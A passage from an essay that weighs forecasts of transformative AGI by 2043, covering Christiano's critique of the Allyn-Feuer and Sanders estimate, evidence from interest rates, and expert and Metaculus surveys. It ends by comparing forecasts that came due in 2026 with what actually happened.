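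Christiano also thought the brain estimate conflicted with what machines could already do. If it were right, copying the part of the brain that handles vision would take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used, yet AI already matched people on many measurable tests of perception. Sanders replied that he did not believe AI had to simulate neurons. He used the brain only as the center of a very wide range, and he expected early AGIs to be inefficient.

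Christiano then turned to self-driving cars. If driving uses a tenth of the brain, and AI needs a thousandth as much computation as the essay's lower figure for the brain, driving would take 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Christiano thought existing cars used about 10¹⁴. On the essay's own assumptions, the cars should fail for lack of computation, so their slow progress can't also be evidence that the algorithms are missing and that learning is slow.

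Sanders called this an excellent argument and said that perhaps he should change his mind, though he was reluctant to. Self-driving cars in 2023 still did badly in heavy snow, or when a firefighter waved them past a burning vehicle, and handling such cases might take orders of magnitude more computation. That is a reasonable defense of the brain estimate, but it doesn't address the complaint that the essay counts the same failures several times.

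Christiano's remaining objection was to multiplying the chances of avoiding each setback. A war would make AGI harder to build by 2043, but not impossible, so he thought a forecast should add up the time lost to setbacks and compare it with the time available. For example, a project with five years to spare might face five possible setbacks, each with a 50% chance of costing two years. It finishes on time if no more than two of them happen, which has a 50% chance, but multiplying the chances of avoiding each one gives 3%.

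The essay is less crude than this example. It put the chance of a severe conflict at 40%, most likely over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, and the chance that such a conflict would delay AGI past 2043 at 75%. Together, these give a 30% chance that war delays AGI past the deadline. The essay assumed that transformative AGI would arrive, if at all, in the last five years before 2043, when even a short delay would matter. It assumed such a late arrival because it judged the technical steps to be so hard, and it acknowledged that anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years should assign the delays a much lower probability.

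### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several readers thought the essay was an example of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a writer splits an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a tiny number. This can make almost anything look unlikely, even things that later happen. People using the method tend to overlook other routes to the same result. They also tend not to fully consider that the later stages are usually easier once the earlier ones have succeeded.

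Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem and gave an example. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than Silver first thought, so his chance of surviving the sixth is higher than 50%.

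They argued that they had avoided this mistake because their steps were general enough to cover many kinds of AI, and because they had assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than the world of 2023. When they applied the same method to 2100, they dropped the requirement for fast learning, raised most of the other estimates, and got 41%. This shows that the method can produce a large number, but not that each estimate for 2043 takes proper account of the others.

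The most damaging criticism came from a commenter who kept the essay's numbers but added three events that could speed up AGI: an international race, an expensive AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of putting the world back on course for AGI by 2043, the total rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it rises to about 3%. Sanders conceded that the essay had assigned no probability to such events, and that including them was "very reasonable" and gives much higher numbers. He also accepted that the estimate for war might rely too much on Taiwan's current share of chip production, since a world that builds many more factories would probably build some of them outside Taiwan.

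### How much AI speeds up AI research

Sanders suggested that he and Christiano disagreed most about how quickly AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed. If AI greatly speeds up research, that would improve algorithms, learning, running costs and robots together. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a speed-up, and that it raises the probability of each of the five technical steps to 90%. With the essay's numbers for the other 90% of cases, the chance of completing all five rises from 1.1% to about 7%.

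The essay's case against a speed-up rests mainly on history. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered steam engines, yet British output per person never grew by more than 1% a year in the 1700s. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, and chip progress never suddenly accelerated.

Sanders also argued that a shortage of equipment would limit how much automation could speed up AI research. He guessed that OpenAI had around 400 employees. Automating half their work would let them do the work of 800, but they would then run short of computers for experiments. If research depends equally on labor and equipment, a standard economic formula implies that four times the labor with the same equipment only doubles the output. He did not think that an AGI as smart and as expensive as a person would change much at first, since millions of smart people already do other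 jobs and AI companies choose not to hire them.

A commenter replied that an AGI could work around the clock, share what it learns and be copied at will, so it would be worth much more than another employee at the same salary. Christiano thought that automating research would bring AGI much closer, even while AI still couldn't do some tasks. He compared judging AI by those tasks to judging people's economic importance by the tasks they can't do.

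Crox reported a threefold yearly gain in algorithms, which fits Christiano's view better. Some of that gain may come from more money and researchers, so it doesn't show how much AI itself contributed.

### The steps in late 2026

The 60% for algorithms now looks too low. In 2023 the authors were struck by how unreliable language models were. By November 2026, public models had reached METR time horizons of up to 27 hours. The 40% for fast learning looks too low for the same reason, at least for work that a computer can check. Sanders said in 2023 that he was open to raising it. But he doubted that an AI could become a great swimming teacher by practicing on thousands of children at once, and success at programming is weak evidence that it could.

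The 16% for cost also looks too low. In the paper's calculation, AGI would have to use 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation than the brain. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they improve by that much in about six to eight years. This comparison is loose, because nobody knows how far the systems of 2023 were from the brain's efficiency, and cheaper training doesn't always make a system cheaper to run. But a reduction of this size no longer seems remote.

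It is less clear whether AI can do nearly all valuable work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean tasks and messy, real-world ones among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Experimenters have tried to measure this gap by having AI run simulated vending machines, organize live events, and manage a real café and shop, where it deals with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

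Sanders also said in advance how the spread of self-driving taxis would change his mind. Taxis that were common across the United States by 2030 but rare elsewhere would match his expectations. If they spread quickly to countries with unfamiliar signs and rules, he would become much more confident that AGI was near. Success in a few American cities therefore doesn't count against his forecast.

Faster progress in software helps less with the steps on robots, chips and power, because factories and power plants take years to build. These steps now matter more to the result. Raising the probabilities for algorithms to 90%, fast learning to 80% and low cost to 60%, without changing the other estimates, gives an overall chance of about 4.5%. That is 11 times the original estimate but less than a quarter of Beckstead's 20%. To reach 20% this way, a reader also has to be more optimistic about manufacturing,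 or expect the technology early enough that a war or new regulation would not delay it past 2043.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not appear to have published a new estimate. In the 2023 discussion, Sanders guessed, without much thought, that the chance was about 3% by 2053, and said that AGI too expensive to be transformative was much more likely by 2043. He also wrote that he would stop posting on the forum for a while, so his silence there is only weak evidence that he still believes the 0.4%.

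## How market prices, surveys and forecasts moved from 2022 to 2026

Few other forecasters gave a probability as low as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did, but few of them were answering the same question. The comparable forecast closest in time to the Fund's 20% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute closed on October 31, 2022, five weeks after the Fund announced its prize. For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other risks worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050, so the organizers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

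The tournament's main AGI question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the book *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, the organizers also asked about AGI in nearly the Fund's words, though without the $25 price or the clause about extinction. Hadshar gives the medians:

| Event | Superforecasters | All experts |
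|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labor, or transforms the world as much, by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |

A straight line between the first two rows gives roughly 13% for superforecasters and 30% for experts by 2043, and Beckstead's estimate falls between the two. The third row supports his estimate much less, because superforecasters gave something close to the Fund's AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, 27 years after the Fund's date.

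Some of the drop from 20.5% to 13% makes sense, because Bostrom might call a system AGI long before it could replace all labor. But the forecasters' answers were also inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The follow-up survey had no scoring and no discussion, so people may have answered it quickly. The tournament question had few respondents, at most 32 superforecasters and 15 experts.

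### What interest rates imply

Halperin, Mazlish and Chow, whose essay won one of Open Philanthropy's 2023 prizes, looked for a forecast in market prices. They considered AI that either makes the economy grow explosively or kills everyone. Both prospects give people less reason to save. Someone who expects to be many times richer in 2040 doesn't need to put money aside for 2040, and someone who expects to be dead has no use for it. If enough people save less and borrow more, real interest rates (rates after inflation) have to rise. In a standard economic model,

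*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction and *g* is the growth of consumption. The remaining term, *γ*, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, a firm expectation that growth will jump from 2% to 30% a year raises the interest rate by 28 percentage points. A 5% yearly chance of extinction raises it by five.

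When the essay came out in January 2023, long-term inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 1.5%. The essay concluded that markets did not expect either kind of AI in the next 30 years.

This is stronger evidence against near-certain AGI than against a 20% chance of it. Suppose AGI, whether it goes well or badly, would make the payout of a 20-year bond worthless to its owner. Investors who give this a 20% chance will pay 20% less for the bond, which raises its yield by only about 1.1 percentage points. A 50% chance adds about 3.5 points and a 5% chance adds a quarter of a point. Low yields therefore suggest that investors didn't think AGI was more likely than not, but they are weak evidence about whether investors put the chance at 5% or 20%. By 2025 yields had risen to between 2% and 3%. A 20% chance of AGI could explain a rise of that size, but so could heavier government borrowing.

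The usual reply to the essay is that most investors have never thought seriously about AGI. Halperin and his coauthors allowed for this, and pointed out that anyone who expects AGI can bet on rates rising. But the bet pays off in time to be useful only if other investors change their minds before AGI arrives. Expecting AGI could also make some people save more. A worker who thinks AI will take her job in ten years, and that owners of capital will receive most of the gains, has a good reason to buy capital now.

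### Tasks and occupations

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* drew answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The questions were nearly identical to those in its 2022 survey of about 700 researchers. The main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes physical tasks, but the machines only have to be capable of the work, not deployed. Respondents also had to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science, whereas Beckstead's 20% allowed for wars and regulation.

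Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys.

AI Impacts also asked about full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 date is 69 years after the one for HLMI, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Perhaps people who picture a surgeon or a judge think of obstacles that don't come to mind when the question is about "tasks".

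In a single 2023 survey, researchers' forecasts were above or below the Fund's depending on the question. They gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 42% by 2043, roughly double Beckstead's figure. They gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116, which by the same method gives about 13% by 2043, roughly two-thirds of his figure.

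The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgment (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. But he adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

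### Metaculus and its model car

Forecasters on the website Metaculus can change their answers whenever they like, so its medians show movement that occasional surveys miss. About 1,900 people have answered Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question that Anthony (2020) opened in January 2020. The criteria, which Manifold, another forecasting site, has copied in full, require a single system that can:

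- pass as human for two hours in a chat with text, images and audio, while judges try to expose it;
- control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions;
- average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

| Date of forecast | Median date for the system | Wait |
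|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2022 | 2040 | more than 17 years |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | under 8 years |
| Late 2026 | April 15, 2030 | under 3½ years |

In October 2025, the community gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2028 and a 75% chance by June 2045. That already implied a chance of nearly 75% before 2043.

These criteria leave out most of what makes the Fund's question hard, because they set no limit on running costs and require only one successful demonstration with the model car. A laboratory could meet all four in 2030 with a system that no hospital or building firm would use. The medians are good evidence that forecasters now expect faster progress, but they can't replace a forecast of AGI as the Fund defines it.

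### The expert panel of spring 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month, uses a definition of AGI closer to ordinary employment. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Panelists forecast whether and when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

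The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports survey answers from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it arrives by then, they gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Linear interpolation between 2039 and 2050 gives a chance of about a third by the start of 2043. Multiplying that by 80% gives an overall chance of about 26%.

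This figure is rough, partly because of the straight line but more because the calculation multiplies two medians that may come from different people. For example, three panelists might give AGI chances of 50%, 80% and 100% before 2100, and place 33%, 10% and 60% of that probability before 2043. The medians, 80% and 33%, multiply to about 26%, but the panelists' own chances for 2043 are about 17%, 8% and 60%, with a median of 17%.

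LEAP's definition is also easier to meet than the Fund's in two respects. It leaves out physical work, and it would count a system that costs $300 an hour to replace a professional who costs $60. It is harder to meet in another respect, because it requires AI to beat nine professionals out of ten, which the Fund's didn't. Overall, LEAP's definition is probably easier to meet, so the 26% these experts gave in 2026 may correspond to no more than the 20% Beckstead gave in 2022.

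Another question in the same survey produced a higher estimate. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver, which classes electricity as a "technology of the century" and agriculture as a "technology of the millennium". On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with agriculture or higher. A ranking that high is close to the Fund's transformation standard. Experts may think AI could transform the world before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI. But the 35% is an average, which a few very high estimates can raise without moving the median.

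The panel's views changed only modestly. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered in mid-2025, the average rating rose by 0.20 points on the ten-point scale for experts and by 0.39 for superforecasters.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts more, but it forecasts different milestones. One is the Automated Coder, AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland.

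Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland gave median dates for an Automated Coder that were about two years apart, but they disagreed far more about how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo was 90% confident it would arrive by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. This difference matters for a question about 2043, because Lifland thought coding would probably be automated by 2030 but still left a substantial chance that it wouldn't be by 2043.

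On November 10, the group moved its dates much earlier, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had given under a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. All of the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A company with this AI would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

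That last milestone resembles LEAP's AGI, since both cover non-physical work. The median LEAP expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance by 2039, so most of this disagreement is about pace rather than definitions. Some of it may arise because LEAP's panelists answered six months before METR published its estimate. The update also relies heavily on that one estimate, which covers one company, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

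Neither milestone includes cheap robots. Someone could accept the November update in full and still doubt that machines will do every plumber's job for $25 an hour by 2043, but they would have to believe that 15 years of automated research would neither solve robotics nor transform the world in some other way.

### Forecasts that have come due

By late 2026, some shorter-term forecasts from the same groups had come due, and most had underestimated the pace of progress. For example, when the LEAP survey opened on April 20, the longest METR time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

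Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, scored his own forecasts along with other people's:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
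| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel on both tests. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events they predicted within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

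The AI Futures Project's best-known forecast, the scenario *AI 2027*, instead predicted progress that was too fast. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. This error is small compared with the others, which gives the group's newer dates some credibility, but it also shows that these forecasters can be too early.

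If LEAP's experts are making the same kind of mistake about AGI, correcting it could raise the 26% estimate substantially. If everything they expect after May 2026 happens in half the time, January 2043 corresponds to late 2059 on their original schedule, and the same calculation gives a little over 50%, above the Fund's upper prize threshold. If progress is only a quarter faster than they expect, the result is about 35%.

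One reason not to apply the whole correction is that the misses aren't independent. Todd explains many of his by a single uncertainty in early 2025, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and a forecaster who guesses wrong about that will be wrong on every test that follows the trend. Another is that the largest misses were on math and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer. Forecasters greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, but they have been roughly right so far about how quickly it changes the economy, which matters more for the Fund's definition. Most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's own forecast for AI revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may even prove too high.
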